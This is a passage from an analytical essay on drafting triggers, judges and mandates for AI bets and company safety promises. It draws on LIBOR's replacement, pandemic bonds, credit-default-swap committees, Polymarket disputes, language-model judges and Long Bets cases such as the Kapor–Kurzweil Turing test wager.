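A trigger that requires any two of seven milestones can be more likely to go off misleadingly than one that relies on a single milestone. Suppose each milestone has an independent 10% chance of being met misleadingly. The chance that at least two are is 1 − 0.9⁷ − 7 × 0.1 × 0.9⁶, or about 15%, compared with 10% for a single milestone. Requiring four out of seven would cut it to about 0.3%. Real benchmarks offer less protection than that, because the same general progress and the same leaked questions can raise many scores at once.

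Some of the drafting was careful. The cloud-price condition covers successors to the three named companies' services, and where two estimates of falling prices differ, it uses the one that favours the other side. If the bettors disagreed about whether a robot met the conditions, they would email the first author of the paper or video and ask. That person would know the robot well but also have a reason to say yes.

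### When the measure disappears

For decades, banks and their customers based interest payments on the London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR), an average of the rates at which large banks said they could borrow from each other. Contracts worth around $200 trillion used the dollar version. But banks had largely stopped making the loans that LIBOR was supposed to measure, and some had manipulated the rates they reported. In 2017 the British regulator announced that it would stop requiring banks to submit rates after 2021. The main dollar rates ended in June 2023.

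Many of the contracts had a fallback clause, but their drafters had planned only for days when the rate was temporarily unavailable. Typically, someone had to ask several banks for quotes and, if they didn't answer, use the last published rate. Once LIBOR ended for good, that would have turned a variable interest rate into a fixed one for the rest of the loan. Changing the terms of a bond often required every holder's consent, which was practically impossible to get.

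The US Congress passed the Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR) Act in March 2022. Where a contract has no workable fallback, the law substitutes a rate chosen by the Federal Reserve and based on SOFR, which measures the cost of actual overnight loans backed by government bonds. It also overrides clauses that call for polling banks, and it protects people who use the new rate from lawsuits over the switch.

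SOFR is usually lower than LIBOR was, so the law adds a fixed margin to SOFR (0.26161 percentage points for three-month loans). A replacement benchmark for AI would need a similar conversion, because 90% on an old test might correspond to 60% on a new one. Congress is unlikely to set that conversion for a bet or a company's promise. The best time to work it out is while both tests are in use and the same models can be scored on both.

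A discontinued contest caused similar trouble for a question on Metaculus, a forecasting website, about when the first "weakly general" AI will be announced. One of the question's four conditions is passing a Turing test, in which judges converse with a program and a person and try to tell them apart. The test must be of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for chatbots. The contest dropped its panel of judges in 2019 and then ended, and no program had ever won that medal.

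*On the Loebner Silver Prize a Turing test* reconstructs the rules of the 2018 contest from archived web pages. Each of four judges spent 25 minutes questioning a program and a person, and a program had to fool half the judges to win silver. Even a perfect imitation, which would leave all four judges guessing, would fool at least two of them only 69% of the time (11 times in 16).

The question remained usable because it requires an equivalent test, not the medal itself. Metaculus staff interpreted this as a demanding test by reasonably well-informed judges. A companion question, Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), required the medal. It opened about two years after the last contest, and Metaculus resolved it as "Ambiguous" in March 2025.

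In October 2026 the main question was still open, with a median forecast of 3 September 2027. Forecasters gave a 25% chance to dates before 23 September 2026, a date that had already passed. Some of those forecasts may have been old, but some forecasters may have believed that an existing system could pass if someone ran the test. A trigger that needs a test should therefore name who will run it and who will pay.

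Metaculus has a second question, about a stronger form of general AI, that describes its test directly instead of borrowing one from a contest. A copy on the forecasting site Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly*, gives the test as two hours of adversarial conversation in which participants can send text, images and audio. The median forecast on Metaculus was November 2030.

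People who base a private bet on a Metaculus question run the extra risk that the site will close or change the wording. They can limit this risk by copying the criteria into their own agreement, or by agreeing to cancel the bet if the wording changes and either side objects.

### When the measure reacts too late

In 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of pandemic bonds to get money quickly to poor countries in an outbreak. Investors received high interest and stood to lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met fixed conditions. A coronavirus outbreak had to have lasted 12 weeks, still be growing, and have killed at least 250 people, including at least 20 in a second country.

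These conditions protected investors from paying for a small outbreak, but they also delayed payment while a large one spread. If deaths double every week, they multiply by 4,096 in 12 weeks. The World Health Organization received the first reports of what became COVID-19 on 31 December 2019 and called it a pandemic on 11 March 2020. The 12 weeks ended in late March, and the growth condition wasn't confirmed as met until mid-April, when more than 100,000 people had died worldwide. The bonds and related contracts then paid about $196 million, which the World Bank's pandemic fund divided among 64 countries.

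The bonds had already paid nothing for one outbreak. An Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people, but too few of them died in a second country to trigger a payout. A smaller cash fund with looser rules did send money.

A slow trigger does little harm in a bet, because the winners can wait. Growth of 15% takes up to a year to build and about another month to appear in the statistics. If a company promised to stop training when the same evidence appeared, it would stop about a year after the boom began. For such a promise, the drafter should add up the waiting period and the time needed to collect and check the data, and ask how much could go wrong in the meantime. A lower threshold for a modest first step, such as extra testing, can make up for some of the delay.

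With these provisions, the invented promise to stop training at a benchmark score of 90% might read:

> We will pay the Institute for Model Testing to run version 2 of the Research Tasks Benchmark on our best model every quarter until the end of 2036. We will stop training new models if the score is above 93%. If it is from 87% to 93%, the institute will test the model on 500 new questions within 30 days, and we will stop if that score is 90% or higher. If the benchmark is withdrawn or its questions leak, the institute will choose a replacement and set the equivalent score by testing the same models on both. We will not start a new training run while a retest or replacement is pending.

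The final sentence gives the company a reason to settle the matter quickly, because without it the company could keep training during the search for a new benchmark. The institute still has to judge whether questions have leaked and which replacement is fair.

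## How to appoint a judge and write the instructions

Suppose the company's next model scores 95% on the Research Tasks Benchmark, a score that should stop training, and the company says that leaked questions inflated the result. Under the redrafted promise, the fictional Institute for Model Testing judges that claim. But the promise doesn't specify what evidence the institute should accept, how sure it must be or how long it may take. Such instructions make up a judge's mandate, and a full mandate covers eight choices.

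| Choice | A possible term for the institute |
|---|---|
| Who judges | Three scientists whom neither the company nor a competitor has employed in the past three years |
| Evidence | Anything published, plus the company's training records, which the panel may read in confidence |
| Wording and purpose | Follow the wording; if it has two reasonable readings, choose the one that better keeps AI progress slow enough for people to check |
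| Standard of proof | The company must show that a leak more likely than not raised the score above the threshold |
| Deadline | 30 days; if the panel misses it, the score stands |
| Reasons | A public explanation, including any dissent |
| Review | If the panel splits, five other scientists decide within another 30 days |
| Succession | Two substitutes for each panel; a named university takes over if the institute closes |

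The choice of judge limits the other choices. For example, thousands of anonymous voters can't write a joint explanation, and a named expert may die before the deadline.

### The parties themselves

A party can judge its own commitment if the facts are public and denying them would be embarrassing. Barnett and Besiroglu, for example, conceded their bet on AI milestones years before it was due.

This works less well when more money is at stake. In a credit default swap, the seller pays the buyer if a third party, such as a company or a government, gets into a defined kind of financial trouble, called a credit event. *Function, Governance and Membership of the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees* (2024), a review that the law firm Linklaters wrote for ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade association, describes how traders settled these contracts before 2009. A buyer who believed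 that a credit event had occurred sent the seller a notice citing published evidence. If the two disagreed, the payment could wait until they resolved the dispute. Many traders had bought protection from one firm and sold it to another, so one dispute could hold up a chain of payments.

A company that judges its own safety promise is in the position of a swap seller, because a "yes" would cost it money. The public is worse off than a swap buyer, because the company holds most of the evidence and outside reviewers such as METR can't overrule its verdict.

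### A named individual

Two bettors can instead choose a person they both trust, or an organisation, as people do on Long Bets. A single judge is quick and can ask the parties what they meant. The main drawback is the time the judge has to spend, and *Of arguments and wagers*, by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2014), suggests a way to save it.

In his scheme, Alice and Bob bet with the judge, Judy, on how she will rule. If each thinks they have at least a two-thirds chance of convincing her, each will stake $200 against her $100. The loser pays Judy $200 and she pays the winner $100, so she earns $100 for hearing the case whichever side wins. If one side won't bet, she can declare the case settled without hearing it. A commenter objected that the odds would depend partly on which side could better afford to lose. That would be a serious flaw in a dispute between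 an AI company and a small charity.

ISDA's review rejected letting one person or law firm decide every credit event, because they would have too much influence, with no appeal. That risk is acceptable in a $500 bet between two friends, but hard to justify if the ruling could cost a company $500 million.

### A standing committee

Since 2009, five regional Determinations Committees have decided whether credit events have occurred, and each ruling binds everyone who holds a standard contract. The industry designed the system itself. According to the NZ Herald, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York called for an overhaul after Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008. Executives of the largest dealers and fund managers then met at Goldman Sachs's headquarters and assigned the decisions to a committee of firms like their own.

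Most of the committees now have 11 voting members, of which eight are dealers, including JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs, and three are investment firms (DC Administration Services, *DC Secretary Announces Annual Determinations Committees Outcome*, 2026). Two clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers to guarantee payment, take part without a vote. A ruling on a credit event needs 80% of the votes, which ISDA (2012) presented as a safeguard against either side of the market. When all 11 members vote, nine must agree, so any three can block a decision.

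If less than 80% of the committee agrees, the question goes to three outside reviewers, such as retired judges or people with at least ten years' relevant experience. Under ISDA's *Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees Rules* (2023), the reviewers read written arguments, may hear oral ones, and normally rule within 12 business days of the referral. By April 2024, the committees had used this procedure only four times. GlobalCapital's *ISDA overhaul is grounds for dancing in the street* describes a case that was heading for outside review because a committee couldn't reach 80% agreement on whether a government intervention at the Portuguese bank Novo Banco was a credit event.

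A committee's ruling can be far from what an ordinary observer would expect, as one on Credit Suisse was in 2023. Swiss authorities had arranged for UBS to rescue the bank and had wiped out about $17 billion of its riskiest bonds. A trader then asked the committee whether a bankruptcy credit event had occurred. One part of the definition applies if a firm becomes insolvent, can't pay its debts, or admits in certain official proceedings that it can't. The trader submitted more than a thousand pages, and the rules left the committee to find any facts in them that met the test. It decided that no such event had occurred. ISDA's review points out that a borrower can be in obvious trouble without meeting any of the specific tests. In that case, responsibility for the missed trigger lies with the drafters of the definition, not the committee.

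The committees are fairly fast. Over five years, they answered 57% of 142 questions within 30 days, although some answers took months. Most of the people Linklaters consulted thought the decisions were generally right, but nine of the organisations consulted were committee members.

The bigger worry is that members often hold swaps whose value depends on their own rulings. The rules in force in 2024 allowed the people voting to know their firm's position, and didn't let a member step aside because of a conflict of interest. Most of the regulators consulted called this their main concern. One noted that the banks that manipulated LIBOR also had policies on such conflicts. ISDA (2026) announced a new independent administrator for the committees and said the agreed changes included moving the decisions to a body without market participants.

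A standing committee makes sense for swaps because one ruling settles many contracts. No single bet on AI could pay for a standing committee, but if several AI companies adopted similar capability thresholds, they could share one. It would also build up earlier decisions to draw on, which a panel meeting once in 2045 would lack.

### A crowd vote

Polymarket sends its disputes to people who hold UMA, a cryptocurrency token. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, and Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, describe the procedure:

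1. Someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, which they lose if the proposal turns out to be wrong.
2. Others have between two hours and two days to challenge it by posting a bond of their own. If nobody does, the proposal stands. Only about 1.5% of proposals to UMA meet a challenge.
3. After a first challenge, someone can make a new proposal, which others can challenge in turn.
4. If the dispute continues, token holders vote, and those with more tokens have more votes. They submit sealed votes and reveal them later, so that nobody can copy anyone else. This takes two to four days.
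5. Voters on the losing side forfeit some of their tokens.

By October 2025, users had disputed 558 of about 140,600 Polymarket events, and Wen and colleagues put the trading volume involved at $972 million.

A quarter of that volume came from the question of whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July 2025. It attracted $242 million in trades, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*. In June, Zelensky attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. The first proposed answer was "yes". According to Bankless, challengers then proposed "no", and a challenge to that proposal sent the question to the token holders. The final answer, "no", came nine days after the original "yes".

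The "yes" side relied on the wording of the criteria. Calvin Hamilton, a UMA community member quoted by DL News, argued that what mattered under the criteria was whether the media believed it was a suit, not whether the voters did. The *New York Post* had called it a suit. So had one of Polymarket's own accounts, as Protos' *Polymarket suitgate* points out. The "no" side could say that the outfit lacked a tie and matching pieces, and that UMA had already ruled "no" in May on an identical market, when Zelensky wore something similar. If Hamilton described the criteria correctly, "yes" was probably the better answer. But it would have been hard to reconcile with the May ruling.

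More than 57% of the trading, or about $138 million, took place in the last six days, after the market should have settled. By then the facts about the suit were fixed, so traders were betting on the vote. Voters also had an incentive to predict how others would vote, because those on the losing side forfeit tokens. An earlier ruling is an easy guide to how others will vote, even if that ruling was wrong.

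Voters can also hold positions in the markets they decide. Stanford political economist Andrew Hall argues in a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets* that this undermines trust even when they vote fairly. UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur rejected claims that anyone had manipulated the suit vote, but outsiders can't easily check because the voters are largely anonymous. Bloomberg Law's *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders* (2025) describes traders arguing over outcomes in an online chatroom.

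The question "Has any company built AGI?" would leave such voters much more room for interpretation than the question about a suit did. Polymarket's regular markets on which company has the best AI model avoid most of this difficulty by naming a public leaderboard and specifying which version of its ranking counts.

### A language model fixed in advance

Hall proposes replacing the voters with a language model. Whoever creates a contract would specify the exact version of the model, its instructions and the sources it may search. They would record all this on a blockchain, a public ledger that nobody can quietly edit. When the contract comes due, the model reads the evidence and decides. It has no money at stake and nobody can bribe it. Hall accepts that models make mistakes but argues that they only need to be predictable, because traders can allow for a known bias in the price. That works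 for a market, but a promise to stop training protects people who never chose the judge, and a wrong decision can harm them even if it was predictable.

Models resolve ordinary forecasting questions well. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents resolve 1,499 questions, with about 95% accuracy. Their company, FutureSearch, notes that agents struggle to show that something did not happen. This is a drawback for AI commitments, where the right answer may be "not yet" every year until the final year.

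Kota gave 1,189 resolved questions from the prediction market Kalshi to GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3, three models that are weak by late-2026 standards. All three saw the same search results. The best model alone was right 82.4% of the time, and a vote weighted by each model's confidence was right 83.4% of the time. A majority vote of three judges who are each right 80% of the time would be right about 90% of the time if their mistakes were independent, but these models tended to make the same mistakes.

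When the models could read each other's answers and revise their own, accuracy fell to about 76%, because some switched from right answers to wrong ones that other models had stated confidently. Human panels may make the same error, and a mandate can guard against it by requiring members to write down their verdicts before they talk.

The models were most useful for sorting easy questions from hard ones. All three agreed with high confidence on 47% of the questions, and they were right on 97.9% of those. On the rest, the weighted vote must have been right only about 71% of the time, so a sensible mandate would send those questions to people.

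Wen and colleagues tested five models on 259 Polymarket disputes, running each model three times per dispute. The best agreed with UMA's final ruling 89.6% of the time and the worst 71.4%. Agreement with UMA isn't the same as accuracy, as the suit shows. The models also had web access and were only told to ignore anything published after the ruling, so some may have seen the outcome.

The choice of model can also decide who wins. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* reports an experiment by staff of Kleros, a service that sends disputes to randomly chosen online jurors. They gave two models 99 customer complaints against Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, along with the same rules the human jurors had received. ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in three cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14, which was closer to the jurors' results.

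The experimenters then ran the cases through the next version, Claude Opus 4.8. It agreed with its predecessor in 88 of the 99 cases, but 10 of the 11 changes favoured the company, whose success rate rose from 86% to 95%. In one case, a customer disputed a charge of about $60 on a card dormant since 2022, and Lemon produced no evidence that the customer had authorised it. The older version inferred fraud, while the newer one ruled that the customer hadn't proved it. A company that knew about this difference could choose the version more likely to rule in its favour.

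In December 2025 Gooen, of the forecasting nonprofit Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), proposed sampling models' judgments many times to explore and reduce their variation. Sampling can average out random differences between runs, but it can't remove a consistent lean like the one in the Lemon cases unless the sample includes models that lean the other way.

### Whether a model chosen today can judge in 2040

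A model chosen in 2026 could probably still run in 2040 if its developer has released its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The parties could store the weights with the software needed to run them and check that nobody had altered them. A model available only through a company's website is a poor choice because companies often retire models within a few years.

The greater difficulty is that the model would have no information about events after 2026 except what the parties or a search engine gave it. It could probably check whether an agency had published a specific number, but it would be much less reliable at judging whether a new kind of system built in 2038 could do a laboratory's work. It might miss faults in a demonstration that any expert in 2040 would notice, much as an expert from 2012 would struggle to assess today's AI agents.

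A frozen model is also easier to game than Hall suggests. Anyone with a copy could spend 14 years testing which press releases and reports produce a "yes" verdict, and a company could then publish the version that worked best. This is also the main weakness of a benchmark that everyone knows in advance.

Fixing the method of choosing the model is safer. The mandate could require several leading models from different developers in 2040, exclude any developer with a stake in the result, and have someone independent select the versions at random. The instructions to the models would stay the same, and if the models disagreed, a person would decide. The parties lose some predictability because they can't test the judge when they sign, but they get a judge able to assess the technology in question.

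### Evidence, wording and proof

The judge's instructions should rank the sources of evidence they name, because those sources can conflict. Hall describes a Polymarket contract on Venezuela's 2024 presidential election, in which traders exchanged more than $6 million. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. The contract's two sources, "official information" and "a consensus of credible reporting", therefore pointed to different winners. The choice of source also matters. The result of a contract on territory in Ukraine depended on one online map, which someone allegedly edited.

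The Determinations Committees use only information that is public or that they can publish. This lets traders check the basis of a ruling, but a committee can miss a credit event that it can't prove from such sources. The same rule would seriously hamper a judge of an AI company's promise, because the company's most important test results are often private. The judge needs confidential access, and the mandate should specify what happens if the company refuses to give it. The party that holds the records should usually bear the burden of proof. In the Lemon case, the customer lost for lack of proof, although the company was better placed to show who had authorised the charge.

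ISDA's review recommends that the committees start from the text, read it in context, and use its commercial purpose to choose between possible readings. It rejects letting them consider "how the product is supposed to work" as a separate ground for a decision, because traders could then no longer predict rulings from the text. Predictability matters less for a bet whose terms nobody will consult until it ends, so bettors can give purpose more weight, but they should write the purpose down so that the judge doesn't have to guess it.

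The mandate should also specify a date, and the judge should interpret words as they were understood on that date. In Christiano's scheme, Judy learns facts during the argument but reads each claim as she would have read it at the start. Bob can't win by revealing that "efficient" has a special technical meaning unless she would have understood it that way at the start. Similarly, a judge in 2040 could read "AGI" as an informed reader would have in 2026.

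Under the committees' rules, members need only act in a "commercially reasonable manner", which doesn't specify how sure they must be. Linklaters recommended the usual civil standard, more likely than not. It also suggested a third verdict, "not proven", for cases without enough evidence. In 2017 a committee dismissed a question about the commodities trading company Noble Group, and then had to rule on whether traders could still pursue the matter between themselves. A "not proven" verdict would close the question until someone brought new evidence. In a bet, the equivalent is to return the stakes. According to FutureSearch, Metaculus annuls roughly 8% of its questions. Annulling a safety promise would do more harm, so the judge's mandate should specify whether training may continue while the answer is "not proven".

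### Deadlines, reasons and review

A deadline needs a default result that applies if it is missed, or the side that benefits from delay will stall. The committees' outside reviewers have a strict timetable, but if fewer than three are available, the process stops until the committee finds more.

Linklaters argued in its review that a committee able to reach a decision should be able to explain it, although one committee member had told the firm that published reasons would give critics a "road map". Linklaters' *Proposed Amendments to the ISDA Credit Derivatives Determinations Committee Rules* (2026) would have the committees aim to publish the key factors behind a ruling, but include dissenting views only if the voting members agreed unanimously. Readers would therefore often miss the best argument against the result. Published reasons are especially valuable when a company judges itself.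 METR could criticise Anthropic's staff survey only because it could see how the company had reached its verdict.

A right of review can depend on a complaint or on a split among the judges. The committees use a split, so traders cannot appeal just because a decision disappoints them, but there is no remedy when the members are unanimous and wrong. In a consultation reported by ISDA (2024), market participants backed letting a simple majority send a question directly to an independent panel. The mandate should also specify whether the result is final, although courts may still intervene if an appointed expert answers a different question from the one in the contract.

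### Succession

Suppose a named judge has a 2% chance each year of dying, falling ill or acquiring an interest in the result. The chance of losing that judge by 2040, 14 years from now, is 1 − 0.98¹⁴, or about 25%. With two substitutes who face the same risk independently, the chance of losing all three is about 1.5%. But the risks aren't independent among AI experts, because a boom that leads one of them to join a laboratory or buy its shares will tempt the others too. At least one substitute should therefore come from outside AI, such as a retired judge.

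Organisations need substitutes as well. QURI, which might have seemed a natural choice to oversee AI judges, announced in June 2026 that it was moving into maintenance mode. Each committee picks its outside reviewers from a pool that it can refill. People who have worked for a member firm in the past three years can't join the pool. If the committee can't agree on whom to pick, the administrator draws names at random from those the committee hasn't excluded. Two parties who expect to disagree in 2040 could adopt the same method now, before either knows which reviewers would favour its side.

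A successor should inherit the mandate but not the power to rewrite it. The committees controlled their own rules until July 2025, when that power passed to a separate governance committee (Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees, 2025). The 2026 draft would give some of it back. A committee could change the rules for a case it was already hearing if it thought the change was in the general interest of the market. The change would need 80% of the votes and, usually, a week of public comment beforehand. That may be useful in a financial emergency, but in an AI commitment it would let the judge change the terms after learning who stood to lose.

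## How bets have been settled, from Long Bets to AI wagers

Long Bets, the Long Now Foundation's wagering site, decided its first bet in 2004, so it has an unusually long public record of how bets are settled under criteria written years earlier. Bets about AI are fewer and more recent, and in several of them the terms turned out not to match what the bettors disagreed about.

### How Long Bets works

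The writers Kevin Kelly and Stewart Brand founded Long Bets in 2002 to make people more responsible about predictions, as Kelly recalls in *The Million Dollar Long Bet*. Kelly's *A Brief History of Betting on the Future* describes a long-term bet he had made in 1995 with the writer Kirkpatrick Sale. Sale predicted that by 2020 a global currency collapse, war between rich and poor, and environmental ruin would happen together, and Kelly staked $1,000 that they wouldn't. William Patrick, who had edited books by both men, judged the bet when it came due. He ruled narrowly for Kelly, and Sale refused to accept the decision.

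The rules of Long Bets leave less room for that. Each side pays at least $200 at the start, so a loser can't withhold the money. The odds are always even and one side always wins outright, which, according to the site, forces bettors to write clear terms. If both bettors are alive and agree on who won, their agreement settles the bet. Otherwise the foundation decides. Rose (2009), who ran the foundation at the time, explained in *Long Bets in 02010* that in practice it asks the bettors first. If the winner has died and the chosen charity has closed, the foundation picks the charity closest to the winner's original intention.

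Few bets have reached this stage. In February 2017, Gwern's *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* counted 29 bets, nine of which had finished. At least four more have since passed their end dates.

Some bets were easy to settle. The science writer John Horgan bet the physicist Michio Kaku that by 2020 nobody would have won a Nobel Prize for a unified theory of nature's forces, and the Long Now Foundation's *12 long bets and predictions about 02020* (2020) names Horgan as the winner. Anyone can look up a list of Nobel laureates, but a committee of experts chooses them, so the bettors got a panel's judgment without appointing one. Because the Nobel committee wants experimental evidence, Kaku would have lost even if someone had found a correct theory that nobody had yet confirmed.

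### Ten years of investment returns

The site's best-known bet was between the investor Warren Buffett and Protégé Partners, a firm that runs funds of hedge funds. Buffett predicted that from the start of 2008 to the end of 2017, the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, would "outperform a portfolio of funds of hedge funds" after fees, costs and expenses. Nobody can buy an index directly, so Buffett used a Vanguard fund that tracks it. Protégé picked five funds of funds.

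Buffett won easily. The index fund returned 7.1% a year, while Protégé's funds averaged 2.2% (Long Now Foundation, *Warren Buffett wins million dollar long bet*). Each side had put $320,000 toward a bond that would be worth $1 million when the bet ended (Fortune, *The Warren Buffett hedge fund bet tightens*, 2011). The bond gained value faster than expected, and the parties moved the money into shares of Buffett's own company, Berkshire Hathaway. Buffett's charity, Girls Inc. of Omaha, received $2.2 million.

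Protégé never published the names of its five funds, so outsiders couldn't check their returns, although Buffett saw the audits. The wide gap between the two sides made this weakness in the evidence easy to overlook. If they had finished a tenth of a point apart, people would have wanted to know how Protégé had averaged the funds and when it had deducted the fees.

The choice of ten years mattered more. Buffett would have lost a four-year bet with the same measure and funds, because Protégé led in the early years, which included the financial crisis, and Buffett's fund first took the lead in the fifth year.

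### Five searches and several possible winners

In 2002 the software developer and blogger Dave Winer bet Martin Nisenholtz, an executive at the New York Times, that blogs would outrank the newspaper's website in Google searches for the top five news stories of 2007. The stakes came to $2,000. The bettors didn't specify who would choose the stories, what to type into Google, when to search or what counted as a blog, so the criterion wasn't fully mechanical even though search rankings are numbers.

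The Long Now Foundation urged the two men to settle the bet themselves, but they asked the foundation to rule, and it had to supply the missing terms. It used the Associated Press's list of top stories because Nisenholtz had suggested that list at the start. Anything people would have recognised as a blog in 2002 counted as one, and only pages on nytimes.com counted as the Times. Blogs won four of the five searches. The blogger Rogers Cadenhead used the same list and got different rankings.

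| Story | Foundation's ranks: Times, best blog | Cadenhead's ranks: Times, best blog |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia Tech killings | 26, 10 | 30, 9 |
| Mortgage crisis | 2, 10 | 1, 19 |
| Iraq War | 24, 5 | 20, 17 |
| Oil prices | 172, 38 | 15, 42 |
| Chinese exports | 57, 3 | 20, 19 |
| Result | Blogs win 4–1 | Blogs win 3–2 |

Cadenhead had the Times ahead on oil prices and only one place behind on Chinese exports, so a small change in the rankings would have reversed the result. In one of the foundation's own searches, the International Herald Tribune, which the Times owned, came ninth and the best blog came tenth. Counting the Tribune as the Times would have cut the blogs' lead to 3–2.

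The bigger problem was that the rankings were a poor proxy for Winer's argument, which was that informed people would come to rely on amateurs they trusted instead of the professional press. Cadenhead (2007), in *Long Bet Winner*, pointed out that a major US news outlet outranked the leading blog on all five stories, and that Wikipedia, barely a year old when the men made their bet, outranked both sides on four of them. The foundation also compared the best commercial page with the best page written by users, including Wikipedia. The commercial pages had an average rank of 1.8 and the users' pages 8.8. The foundation thought this comparison answered the bettors' question more clearly, and under it Winer would have lost.

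The foundation handled a badly drafted bet well. It kept to the terms the bettors had chosen, read "weblog" as people would have in 2002, and published the alternative counts, including the one that contradicted its ruling. The bettors could have spared it most of that work by adding two sentences in 2002 to specify the list, the search phrases, the date and the meaning of "blog". Even with those additions, search rankings would not have been a good measure of whom people trust.

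### A cause that nobody could establish

In 2017 Martin Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, bet the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker that bioterror or bioerror would cause "one million casualties in a single event" within a six-month period starting by the end of 2020. By "bioerror" Rees meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. The stakes totaled $400.

COVID-19 easily passed the bet's threshold. The science writer Matt Ridley notes that it caused about 1.4 million confirmed deaths in the second half of 2020 alone. The outcome therefore depended on where the virus came from. Rees and Pinker agreed that Rees would win if it had come from a laboratory, and that the early consensus for a natural origin wasn't convincing enough to settle the bet. In *Betting men*, a letter to the Spectator, Pinker (2024) admits that neither man had foreseen such an ambiguous chain of events.

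In 2022 Rees and Pinker adopted a substitute test from Metaculus. Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two of 11 listed public health agencies had stated that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. When Ridley went through the list in December 2024, none of the agencies had taken a position. Some, such as China's, were never likely to. Public Health England couldn't, because the British government had replaced it in 2021.

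No two agencies made the statement in time, so Pinker won under the substitute terms. Yet Pinker had told Ridley that he put the probability of a laboratory leak at 0.6, and Rees also thought the odds had tilted that way. If Pinker and Rees had settled the bet by which origin they thought more likely, both would have given it to Rees. Forecasters on the Metaculus question *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* gave the substitute condition a 2% chance, but they were forecasting how cautious agencies would be rather than how the pandemic began.

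Soon afterwards, in January 2025, the CIA said with low confidence that a laboratory origin was more likely. But the deadline had passed, the CIA isn't a public health agency, and it still considered both origins plausible. Fortune (2025) reported that intelligence officials thought the question might never be resolved.

A more precise measure couldn't have fixed this, because the cause itself was unknown. A clause returning the stakes if the cause remained unknown would have suited the evidence better, but Long Bets always requires a winner.

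Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, settled a similar dispute differently. He had bet that new evidence wouldn't, within about two years, lead superforecasters, people with outstanding prediction records, to favour a laboratory leak. In August 2026 the blog's *Open Thread 446* announced that the forecasters' views had barely changed in the latest poll and that Alexander had won $250,000. He conceded that he had bet at least as much on people rarely changing their minds as on the origin of the virus. A poll of forecasters is still a better substitute than a list of government agencies, because forecasters answer when asked.

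### Seventy-two hours of interviews

The oldest bet on the site, which is still open, is about AI. Kapor and Kurzweil (2002), in *Bet 1*, staked $20,000 on the sentence "By 2029 no computer - or 'machine intelligence' - will have passed the Turing Test." Mitch Kapor, a software entrepreneur, thinks the sentence will prove true, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil disagrees.

The sentence alone would be nearly useless as a criterion because Alan Turing, who proposed the test in 1950, didn't specify how long the conversation should last or how expert the judges should be. In *A wager on the Turing test*, Kurzweil (2002) published rules that fill these gaps and specify that "by 2029" means before the end of that year.

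Kapor, Kurzweil and a third member they choose form the committee that runs the test. The committee selects three judges and three people to compete with the computer, none of whom the judges should know. Each judge exchanges text messages with all four candidates for two hours each, so one trial takes 24 hours of interviews. A session has at least three trials, or at least 72 hours of interviews. To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three people.

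In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported a much shorter test in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*.

| | Kapor and Kurzweil's rules | Jones and Bergen's test |
|---|---|---|
| Questioners | Three judges whom a committee selects | Students and paid online participants |
| Conversation | Two hours with each candidate | Five minutes with a person and a program at once |
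| Verdict | Human or machine for each candidate, plus a ranking | Which of the two is the person |
| To pass | Convince two of three judges and match two of three people in the ranking | Do at least as well as the real person |
| Result | None yet; the deadline is the end of 2029 | Questioners picked GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time |

The 73% came from GPT-4.5 when the researchers told it to play a particular kind of young person. Questioners picked it only 36% of the time when it didn't have those instructions. A program has little chance to contradict itself in five minutes of small talk, whereas a judge with two hours can return to an earlier answer or teach the candidate a new game and see how it plays. The result shows that a program can pass a Turing test, but it doesn't meet the terms of this bet. Newer models are far more capable, and forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030,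 will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning in September 2025.

Even these rules have gaps. They require at least three trials but don't specify how many the computer has to pass. A program with a 50% chance of passing each trial would pass at least one of three 87.5% of the time, at least two 50% of the time, and all three 12.5% of the time. The committee's choice of threshold could therefore matter more than several years of technical progress, and two of its three members have money on the outcome.

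The definition of a human has also become harder to apply. Judges, competitors and committee members must all be people whose intelligence has not been enhanced by machine intelligence, even through "the use of an external computer". This was probably meant to exclude people who get help from a machine during the test. Read literally, it might exclude anyone who thinks with the help of a chatbot, and by 2029 that could include most of the people worth choosing.

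Kapor and Kurzweil allowed for such problems. They can amend the rules, but only to correct an inconsistency, a departure from Turing's intent, unfairness or something infeasible. If either man is unavailable, the foundation appoints someone to represent his views. Kurzweil can call a test before 2029 if he raises the money for it, and the final session is due in 2029. This is the best-drafted of the four bets because it has a purpose, a succession plan and limits on amendment. It is also the only one that will take a small organisation to settle.

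### A gold medal and the hardest problem

Christiano thought AI progress would be smooth and fairly predictable, while another AI researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, thought it would come in jumps that surprise people. In late 2021 they looked for a forecast they disagreed on and chose one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Contestants have four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three problems, each worth seven points.

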